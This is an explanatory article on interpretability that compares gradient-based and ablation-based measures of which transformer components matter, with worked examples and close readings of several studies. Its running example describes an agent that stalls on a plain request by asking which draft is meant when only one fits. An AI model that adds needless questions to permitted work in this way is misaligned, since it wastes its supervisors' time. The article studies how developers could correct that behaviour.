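# Gradient importance and causal importance: when the easiest parts of a model to train are not the parts that cause its behaviour

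## What does it mean for a part of a model to be easy to train, or to cause a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. If it later behaves badly, they can train it again and update only some of the weights. One common way to choose which parts to update is to measure how strongly the training signal would change each part. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, can instead test which parts produce the behaviour, so that developers can update those. The two methods often select different parts. This matters for AI safety because some proposals for correcting a model rely on interpretability to decide which parts to change.

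Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, describe a small case of the problem. An agent (a language model that takes actions in software) manages a workspace. A user tells it to send the draft addressed to Sam. The workspace holds exactly one such draft, yet the agent replies "Which draft do you mean?" Each question like this does little harm, but a person who supervises many agents could lose a lot of time answering them. Suppose a developer has a few hundred of these exchanges, each with the reply the agent should have given. Retraining the whole model on them might also stop the agent from asking when two drafts fit the request. The developer would therefore rather change only a few parts of the model, and has to decide which ones.

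### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one version of Llama, for example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The residual stream at each token's position is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

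Each layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions. To continue "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model needs the name "Mary" at the end of the sentence, and attention heads can carry it there from the earlier position. They only carry information forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note that researchers often think of MLP layers as memories, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second adds the associated information to the stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ does this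 to the residual stream $x$:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}) + \text{MLP}\big(x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})\big)$$

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The additions make it practical to study parts one at a time. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output, so a researcher can remove one head's output from the sum and let the rest of the computation continue. "Component" will mean any part that one can study or train separately in this way: an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single weight matrix. It is a convenient unit but not obviously the right one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide along these lines, since one head can respond to several unrelated things and one representation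 can span several layers.

Training changes a model's weights, whereas most causal tests overwrite its activations. Weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the vectors that the model computes afresh for each input, including the output of every head and MLP layer.

### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

Training needs a loss, a single number that is high when the model's output is far from the target. For text, the usual loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is about 0.7, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

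Fine-tuning means training a model further after it has learned from a large body of general text. The main methods differ in where the loss comes from.

- Supervised fine-tuning uses example inputs with the desired outputs, and raises the probability of those outputs.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate model to score answers.
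- Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself has produced. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average score more likely and the others less likely.

Any of these can update all the weights or only some. When developers let chosen components change and freeze the rest, this is restricted training. A popular tool for it is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction, so that the model computes with

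$$W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. The width $r$ that they share is the rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full training adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Hu and colleagues wanted to save memory, but because one can attach the correction to any subset of matrices, LoRA also gives researchers an easy way to confine training to a place they have picked.

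### Gradient importance

Gradient importance measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in one component's weights. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, defines it for component $i$ as

$$G_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{W_i} L \rVert}{\sqrt{N_i}}$$

averaged over many batches of data. Here $L$ is the loss, $W_i$ the component's weights and $N_i$ the number of them. The numerator is the size of the gradient: square every entry that belongs to the component, add up the squares, and take the square root. The denominator corrects for size, because a component with more weights has more entries to add. If a head has 100 weights and every gradient entry is 0.1, the numerator is 1 and the score is 0.1. An MLP layer with 10,000 weights and the same entries has a numerator of 10 and again a score of 0.1. The score is thus a typical gradient per weight.

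A component with a large gradient is easy to train in the sense that a small update to it lowers the loss quickly. If a developer trains only component $i$ and takes one plain gradient descent step with a small step size $\eta$, the loss falls by approximately $\eta \lVert \nabla_{W_i} L \rVert^2$, so the component with the largest raw gradient gives the quickest initial improvement. This approximation holds only near the current weights. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight, so the size of the resulting change depends less directly on the size of the gradient.

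### Causal importance

Causal importance is the change in a behaviour when a component stops making its normal contribution. The simplest test is ablation. The researcher measures the model's performance on a set of inputs, runs the same inputs again while overwriting the component's output, and subtracts:

$$C_i = \text{performance before ablation} - \text{performance after ablation}$$

If accuracy drops from 80% to 50% without the component, the component's causal importance is 30 percentage points. A negative score means the model does better without it. For an unwanted behaviour, such as the agent's needless questions, the natural measure is how often it occurs.

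Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. A component may add roughly the same vector whatever the input, and later layers may depend on that constant. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies with the input, whereas zero ablation removes both.

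Both are blunt. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry the fact that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that handles any of these can spoil the answer. Activation patching lets the researcher vary one of them and hold the others fixed, with a procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda set out roughly as follows:

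1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen component replace the activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

A component that changes the output a lot in this test carries information about which landmark the prompt is about. The test misses components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as one that makes the answer a place rather than a person.

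The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were *necessary*. If a behaviour needs both of two components, disturbing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Anyone who claims that a component is causally important should therefore say which test they used.

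Causal tracing is a sufficiency test that needs only one prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, devised it to find where a model recalls facts. It takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt about the location of the Space Needle and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the same noise but puts back the clean activation at one layer and one token. The indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example where the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 after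 the noise. If putting back one activation raised it to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.4. In practice, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together, which makes the location a little less precise.

All these tests need a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results for all components at once.

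A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. When tests point to a group of components, researchers may propose that the group forms a circuit, then ablate or patch everything outside it to see whether the behaviour remains. A circuit that passes is sufficient for the behaviour on the inputs tested, but it need not be the smallest such set, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Localization is a broader term for any claim that a behaviour depends on particular components, and for any procedure for finding them.

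### Comparing two rankings

Gradient importance and causal importance have different units, so researchers usually rank the components by each measure and compare the rankings. The standard statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$. An invented model with five components shows how it works.

| Component | Gradient importance | Accuracy lost when ablated (points) | Gradient rank | Causal rank |
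|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.17 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Head B | 0.14 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| MLP C | 0.09 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Head D | 0.05 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| MLP E | 0.03 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Call the difference between a component's two ranks $d$, and the number of components $n$. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences here are 9, 0, 4, 1 and 4, which sum to 18, so $\rho = 1 - 108/120 = 0.1$. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. With only five components, chance alone could produce almost any $\rho$, so a result from a small model is stronger evidence if it recurs when researchers retrain the model from different random starting weights.

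The statistic also weights disagreements at the bottom of the list the same as disagreements at the top, but a developer who plans to train two components cares mostly about the top. In the table, the developer would choose heads A and B by gradient, but MLP C and head B by ablation. It therefore helps to look at the rank differences of individual components, as Ye does, alongside the overall correlation.

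### Cause, gradient and successful change

Back in the workspace, "which parts should the developer change?" runs together three questions that have separate answers.

The developer can find which parts of the current model produce the needless question by patching activations between a run in which the agent asks it and a similar run in which the agent acts instead. This doesn't involve a training objective.

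Gradient importance is the usual guide to which parts of a model a given training objective would change most. It depends on the objective as much as on the model. If the developer switches from imitating corrected replies to training on preference pairs, the gradients change and the ranking of parts may change with them. The causes of the present behaviour stay the same, because the model itself has not changed yet.

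The only way to find out where a change would succeed is to make it and test the result. Hase and colleagues list three common standards for edits of stored facts: the edit should change the answer to the given prompt, carry over to paraphrases, and leave unrelated facts alone. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) uses similar standards (acquisition, transfer and boundedness) to evaluate training confined to different regions of a model. A good fix for the agent would stop the needless questions, including in workspaces it has not seen before, and preserve the questions that a user would want. A change at one location might stop the needless questions but also stop many of the useful ones.

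Much research moves between these questions without separating them. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe a common pattern in which researchers use a heuristic to find a candidate location, record the model's activations there, and edit them. If the behaviour changes as expected, the researchers count this as evidence that the behaviour resides in that location. They are inferring from a successful edit that the location already causes the behaviour. Developers who locate a behaviour first and then train the parts they found make the reverse inference, assuming that an edit will succeed where the behaviour is caused. This second assumption is reasonable, as Hase and colleagues say, but neither inference follows from the definitions, so each needs its own evidence.

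## Why can the two come apart?

The two rankings can disagree even when a score has only two parts and no nonlinear functions. Suppose each part multiplies its input by its weight, and the score is the sum of the two products.

| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 0.2 |
| Weight | 0.1 | 10 |
| Contribution (input × weight) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient of the score with respect to the weight | 5 | 0.2 |
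| Gain in the score from one gradient step of size 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

Removing A lowers the total from 2.5 to 2, and removing B lowers it to 0.5, so B matters four times as much as A by ablation. But A's gradient is 25 times B's. The gradient with respect to each weight equals the input that the weight multiplies, so raising A's weight by 0.01 raises the score by 5 × 0.01. The gain from a gradient step grows with the square of the gradient, so the gain through A is 625 times the gain through B.

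Both rankings are correct, because B contributes most of the current score, while small updates to the weights change the score mainly through A. To lower the score by 2, a developer could cut B's weight from 10 to 0 or A's weight from 0.1 to −0.3. The change to A is much smaller, but it leaves B's contribution in place.

Whole weight matrices behave in a similar way. If a matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output $y = Wx$, then for a single token

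$$\lVert \nabla_W L \rVert = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \right\rVert \cdot \lVert x \rVert$$

The size of the gradient for a weight matrix $W$ is the loss's sensitivity to the matrix's output, multiplied by the size of its input $x$. The entries of $W$ affect the gradient only indirectly, by changing the output at which the sensitivity is measured, whereas the contribution $Wx$ depends on them directly. A matrix with large inputs and small entries can therefore have a large gradient while adding little to the residual stream.

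### Several measures share the name "gradient-based"

One can also take the gradient with respect to a part's input instead of its weight. In the example, this gradient equals the weight, which is 0.1 for A and 10 for B, so B's gradient is 100 times larger. Multiplying each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight gives 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for A and 10 × 0.2 = 2 for B, which are exactly the effects of ablating each part.

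The survey by Zhang and colleagues shows where the product comes from. If $F$ is the output of interest and $o$ an internal quantity such as a weight or an activation, then for a small change $\Delta o$

$$F(o + \Delta o) - F(o) \approx \nabla_o F \cdot \Delta o$$

Removing the quantity means setting $\Delta o = -o$, which gives an estimated effect of $-\nabla_o F \cdot o$. The estimate is exact in a linear model, but it is an approximation in a transformer because removing a component is not a small change.

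Whether gradients track causal importance depends partly on the gradient measure. The gradient importance score that Ye tested does not multiply the gradient by the weight. Ye acknowledges that the score measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, not contribution to the output, but tests it because developers commonly use it to decide which parts of a network to delete. Multiplying by the weight would bring the score closer to what ablation measures, but would make it a worse guide to where small updates have the most effect.

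### Redundancy

Suppose two parts each contribute 1 to a total, and the behaviour occurs whenever the total exceeds 0.5. Removing either part leaves a total of 1, so the behaviour continues. Ablating one part at a time would therefore give each a causal importance of zero, although removing both stops the behaviour.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to how interpretability researchers usually define a cause, as something without which the effect would not have happened. When two causes are each enough on their own, which philosophers call overdetermination, neither meets this definition. Mueller argues that methods which intervene on single components will systematically miss such causes, so more data of the same kind would not help.

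Both parts can still receive a sizeable gradient, because a training loss usually depends on the total itself and not only on whether it passes the threshold. But a developer who trains only one part to stop the behaviour has to push its contribution from 1 down to −0.5, where it offsets the other, because reducing it to 0 would not be enough.

Ye found signs of redundancy in small transformers that sort lists of numbers. Removing components with high gradients and little apparent causal role one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as a fourteenfold difference, which somewhat overstates the interaction, because removing more components would do more damage even if they worked independently. If Ye removed two at a time, as in the paper's main comparison, adding their separate effects would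 predict a loss of about 6 points, which is still far below 43.8.

In larger models, other components can also compensate for the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same tendency for individual heads on ordinary text, though the repair was noisy and incomplete.

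Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons (single units inside an MLP layer) carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers weakened these neurons' signal in steps, rather than deleting it outright, and measured how later parts of the model responded. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on should have done nothing until the signal fell below some level. Of those 68, 52 had been opposing the verdict neurons all along.

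Suppose the main part adds 3 to a score and a later part always subtracts half of whatever the main part adds, for a net contribution of 1.5. Ablating the main part removes both the 3 and the −1.5, so the score falls by only 1.5, and it looks as though another part has compensated for half the loss. Ahmad and colleagues picked their 81 candidates because the weights linked them to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may be different for other components.

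Ablating a single component correctly measures the effect of removing it, but a small effect does not prove that the component has no role. Ablating groups of components would reveal the redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly, and 1,000 components already make 499,500 pairs.

### A new objective, or one the model has already met

The choice of objective can make the rankings differ, as the agent that asks needless questions shows. Suppose it asks "Which draft do you mean?" whenever its score for asking is higher than its score for acting. Two parts, C and D, each have an input of 1 and a weight of 1. C's output adds 3 to the score for asking only, and D's output adds 2 to the score for acting only. The agent asks, since asking scores 3 and acting scores 2.

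C causes the agent to ask, because without C it would act. If the developer trains the model to lower the score for asking, the gradient is 3 for C and 0 for D, so the two measures agree. If the developer instead trains it to raise the score for acting, the gradient is 0 for C and 2 for D. Once D's weight passes 1.5, the agent acts, even though C still adds 3 to the score for asking. Neither measure is wrong, since the developer has compared the cause of asking with the easiest way to make the agent act. This difference arises easily in fine-tuning, because the loss usually describes the reply the developer wants, while the causal test concerns the reply the model gives now.

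Gradients also shrink as a model approaches its objective. If the model with parts A and B had learned to produce a score of 2.5, with a loss of (score − 2.5)², the loss would be zero. Training would have nothing left to improve, so the gradient for both parts would also be zero. But both parts would still matter to the result, since removing A would raise the loss to 0.25 and removing B would raise it to 4.

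A language model's gradients tend to be small on text that it predicts correctly and confidently. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is the token's probability minus 1, so it is −0.5 when the probability is 0.5 and −0.001 when the probability is 0.999. When a model already performs a behaviour reliably, the components that cause the behaviour may therefore have tiny gradients on examples of it.

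Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out a case where gradients give no information about causal importance. Researchers often measure an intervention's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones. Before any intervention, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero too. An estimate based on those gradients would rate every component as irrelevant.

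In practice, large models seldom reach an exact minimum, and even there the gradients on individual batches would not vanish. If one batch gives a gradient of +3 and another gives −3, the average gradient is 0 but the average size is 3. Ye averages sizes, so the score would stay above zero in a fully trained model, where it would partly measure how much the gradients differ between batches. A developer who plans to continue training on the same loss can correctly infer from a vanishing gradient that training would change little. The gradient is misleading only when someone uses it to estimate causal importance.

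### Saturation

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one score $s$ varies, the weight on that token is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, a curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. The head is saturated, meaning its weight is so close to the maximum that small changes in the score barely affect it. If activation patching then lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. Multiplying the slope by the change in score gives an estimated drop of 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02, which is too small by a factor of more than 40.

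Whether this counts as an error again depends on the purpose. Small training updates have trouble changing where a saturated head attends, so its small gradient is a fair guide to how easily it trains, but it poorly predicts what happens when the attention moves elsewhere.

The flat region at the bottom of the curve can mislead researchers who rely on patching. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. Copying activations from another natural prompt may not change the score that much, but an intervention tuned by an optimizer can. A site may therefore look unimportant under patching even though training can use it to change the output.

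### Attribution patching and its errors

Saturation causes the most trouble for attribution patching, which estimates the result of a finite intervention from a local slope. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the original run, $a'$ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and $M$ the measure of behaviour. Activation patching measures $M(a') - M(a)$ directly. Attribution patching estimates it as

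$$(a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

with the gradient taken at the original activation. This is the change in the activation times the slope, so it is exact when the rest of the model responds linearly. Unlike Ye's score, it uses the gradient with respect to activations and also takes account of how far the patch moves them.

Attribution patching is attractive because it is fast. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching covers all of them with two ordinary runs of the model and one gradient computation.

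Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the method misses important components. One is saturation, which in their tests mainly affected the parts of attention heads that compute the scores. They address this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

Gradient importance can also differ from causal importance because of cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time switched off, and average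 the absolute values of the results. The error is only in the estimate, so running the actual patch removes it.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) deals with flat slopes by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the attention example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced scores between −2 and 6 gives an estimated drop of 0.78, close to the true 0.88. On six tasks in the small model GPT-2, circuits found with averaged gradients reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as circuits found with the ordinary estimate. Circuits found with actual patching were sometimes better still. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that adapts to the gradients.

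These remedies do not cover everything. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and that the curvature at the patched component is a poor predictor of that error. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated words, for example, ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching. Across fourteen model-task pairs, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

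Zhang and Wang add a second-order term to the estimate to account for how the slope changes along the patch. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the error from 20% to 4% when the model had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to, but only from 53% to 49% when it had to recall facts. Estimates of where a model recalls facts therefore need particular caution.

The errors in attribution patching are fairly regular. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that the same components tended to have errors in the same direction across prompts. They measured effects exactly on some prompts and applied the corrections to others, which cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%.

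It is hard to predict how well attribution patching will work on a new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and actual patching effects in two models that control robots and found a rank correlation of 0.972 in one and 0.097 in the other. Rough estimates can still be good enough for a first search. In the small model that Syed and colleagues examined, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. But on two of three tasks, attribution patching was better than an automated method based on actual patching at recovering circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand.

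Ye reports a weak correlation between gradient importance and causal importance on one of two tasks. Estimation error does not explain this result, because Ye calculated the weight gradients directly and ablated every component rather than using attribution patching. Convergence is also an unlikely explanation, because Ye tested the models on sequences longer than any in training, and they still made many mistakes on them. A mismatch of objectives is unlikely too, because the loss and the accuracy score were for the same task. Input size, saturation and redundancy remain possible explanations, but Ye's joint ablations give direct evidence only for redundancy.

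## How often do the two rankings disagree in the same model?

Ye made the most direct comparison, measuring gradient size and ablation effect for every component of the same small transformers. Each model learned either to reverse or to sort a list of numbers between 1 and 99. Each had four layers, with four attention heads and one MLP per layer, making 20 components. Ye trained the models on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested each at a length from 8 to 11 where it got between 20% and 75% of lists entirely right. Ye argues that above that range, ablating one component changes too little to measure. Ye trained ten models per task from different random starting weights and dropped one reversal model that never reached the range.

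| Task | Models | Average ρ, mean ablation | Lowest and highest ρ | Average ρ, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.59 and 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | −0.18 and 0.64 | 0.34 |

Two unrelated rankings of 20 items correlate beyond ±0.45 about one time in twenty. All nine reversal models exceed that threshold, but only three of the ten sorting models do. The average correlation across the sorting models is still more than three standard errors above zero, so their gradients carried some information about causal importance, but too little to rely on in any one model. Chance alone often produces a correlation as close to zero as −0.18, so Ye goes too far in describing the model with that value as one where gradients actively predict the wrong order.

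Ye took gradients only from the matrices that determine what a component writes to the residual stream, and left out the ones that determine where a head attends. Ablation removes the effects of both. This mismatch may have lowered the correlations somewhat, but it applied to both tasks, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

### Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats

Ye calls a component a Hidden Hero if its ablation rank is at least six places higher than its gradient rank, and a Gradient Bloat if it is at least six places lower. These names are stronger than the definitions, since a component ranked second by gradient and eighth by ablation would count as a Bloat even though it is in the more important half of the model.

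On the sorting task, 66 of the 160 heads (16 in each of ten models) fall into one of the two classes, and their positions follow a pattern.

| Layer | Average gradient size | Heroes (of 40 heads) | Bloats (of 40 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.139 | 6 | 10 |
| Second | 0.172 | 1 | 21 |
| Third | 0.093 | 7 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0.052 | 17 | 0 |

Gradients in the second layer are 3.3 times as large as in the fourth, so the gradient score partly measures a head's depth. Gradients also shrink towards the last layer on the reversal task, where the rankings mostly agree, so the tasks probably differ in where their important components are. Ye hypothesises that sorting needs comparisons between numbers and that the models make these in late layers. Ye does not report comparing each head only with others in its own layer, which would remove the effect of depth.

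Ye also argues that particular heads have stable roles, because one head position in the last layer is a Hero in seven of the ten sorting models. But the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so the third head in one model doesn't correspond to the third head in another. With 17 Heroes among 40 last-layer heads, each position would be a Hero in about four of the ten models by chance, and the probability that at least one of the four positions would reach seven is roughly a quarter. The evidence for the pattern across layers is much stronger than the evidence for stable roles of individual heads.

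Ye tested whether the classes matter by ablating the top two components of each class together and measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Two Heroes removed | Two Bloats removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 36.4 | 10.1 |
| Sorting | 13.9 | 25.4 |

The paper's abstract cites the loss of 36.4 points as evidence that gradients undervalue essential components. That figure comes from reversal, the task on which gradients worked well. On sorting, where the rankings disagreed, removing the high-gradient components did more damage than removing the low-gradient ones. The losses vary so much between models that the difference of 11.5 points could be due to chance. Still, a developer deleting two components from a sorting model would on average have done less damage by following the gradients and deleting the Heroes than by following the single ablations and deleting the Bloats.

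### How much more damage does joint removal do?

Ye attributes the sorting result to redundancy among the Bloats, because removing them together caused a loss of 43.8 points, while removing one caused an average loss of only 3.1. The reported ratio of 14 compares the loss from removing the whole group with the average loss from removing one member. To test for redundancy, the comparison should instead be between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses.

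The forecast depends on how many heads Ye removed. Removing two led to a loss of 25.4 points in the earlier test, so the loss of 43.8 here suggests that Ye removed more than two. The sorting models have 35 Bloat heads in total, an average of 3.5 each. Removing 3.5 heads gives a forecast loss of 3.5 × 3.1, or about 11 points, compared with 6 for removing two. The actual loss is about four times the higher forecast.

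A fourfold excess is still good evidence that single ablations understated what these heads do together, but the excess varies a lot between models. In one model, accuracy fell from 73% to zero when Ye removed the Bloats together, although removing them one at a time had slightly raised it on average. In another, removing a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, so the losses from just two would add up to 18, but removing all the Bloats together lowered it by only 14. Ye also does not report what happens after removing the same number of heads that are not Bloats. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether the Bloats are unusually redundant or whether a model with 20 components fails when it loses several of them.

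### When single ablation is the weaker guide

If single ablations can miss what a group does, selecting by gradient score might sometimes produce a better group. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) reports such a case with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates a model's MLP layers using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use transcoders because their features are often easier to interpret than the model's own neurons.

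Chen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the features that matter for a task. One method replaces one feature's activation at a time and measures the effect on the output. Another, a version of attribution patching, uses the gradient at the places where the feature writes to the residual stream. The researchers then kept only the highest-scoring features and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output, where lower is better. In the task below, the model has to continue a sentence like "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name.

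| Features kept per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B, one at a time | Llama-3.2-1B, gradient | Gemma-2-2B, one at a time | Gemma-2-2B, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Ranking features by the effect of replacing each one alone gave a slightly better first 50, but adding more features after that brought little improvement. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation. On average, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect when replaced alone, so the method could not rank the rest. That can't fully explain the result, because the features added between 50 and 200 on Llama did have measurable effects, and adding them still barely helped. Even nonzero single effects seem to have been a poor guide to which features work well together.

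The gradient method also scores each feature separately, so it does not detect redundancy either. Its advantage is that it gives a usable score to features whose individual removal changes nothing. To take some account of interactions, Chen and colleagues added a score for pairs. If $M$ is the amount of behaviour that a set of features restores, the synergy of features $b$ and $c$ is

$$M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

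Positive synergy means that two features have a larger effect together than their separate effects would predict. In Llama, a feature for words starting with "J" had a synergy of 0.156 with a feature for given names. Its synergy with a feature for "Jacob" was −0.375, which suggests that those two features carry overlapping information. Giving features just below the cut-off extra credit for positive synergy reduced the divergence at 50 features from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma, but made no difference at 200 features.

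### Scoring sets of components

Testing pairs of components gives only a partial causal account. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a complete account of $n$ components would need a run for every subset, or $2^n$ runs. That is about a million for Ye's models and more than $10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, avoid this by learning which sets are worth testing. They give the example of GPT-2's "name movers", the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. GPT-2 also has backup name movers, which take over when researchers disable the primary ones. Patching the primary group alone therefore has an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, which makes the backups look more important.

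The researchers correct for this by holding some later components at their original values, so that they cannot react to the patch. They call these components witnesses. If $M$ is the set of heads under test, $W$ the witnesses, and $Y$ the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, the effect of the set is

$$Y(M\ \text{original},\, W\ \text{original}) - Y(M\ \text{patched},\, W\ \text{original})$$

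In ordinary patching, the heads in $W$ would recompute their outputs after the patch. With witnesses, the primary name movers' effect rises to 1.16 and the backups' effect falls to 0.60.

To rank all the heads in a model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a procedure they call JuntaLearner:

1. Give every head an adjustable number that determines how likely the procedure is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of heads of a given size and, if desired, choose witnesses from the later heads.
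3. Patch each set with activations from a contrasting prompt and measure the effect.
4. Adjust the numbers so that sets with larger effects become more likely, and repeat.
5. Reduce the set size in stages. Large sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and small sets help to separate the members.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded during the whole run.

This procedure takes gradients with respect to the chance that a head is selected, and it computes them by patching whole sets of heads. These gradients have little in common with the size of a weight gradient.

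The resulting rankings were compared with others on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Higher scores are better in every column below, and they give most weight to small groups of top-ranked heads.

| How the heads were ranked | Target behaviour lost when top heads are patched | Behaviour kept when all other heads are patched | Target loss minus average loss on other tasks |
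|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
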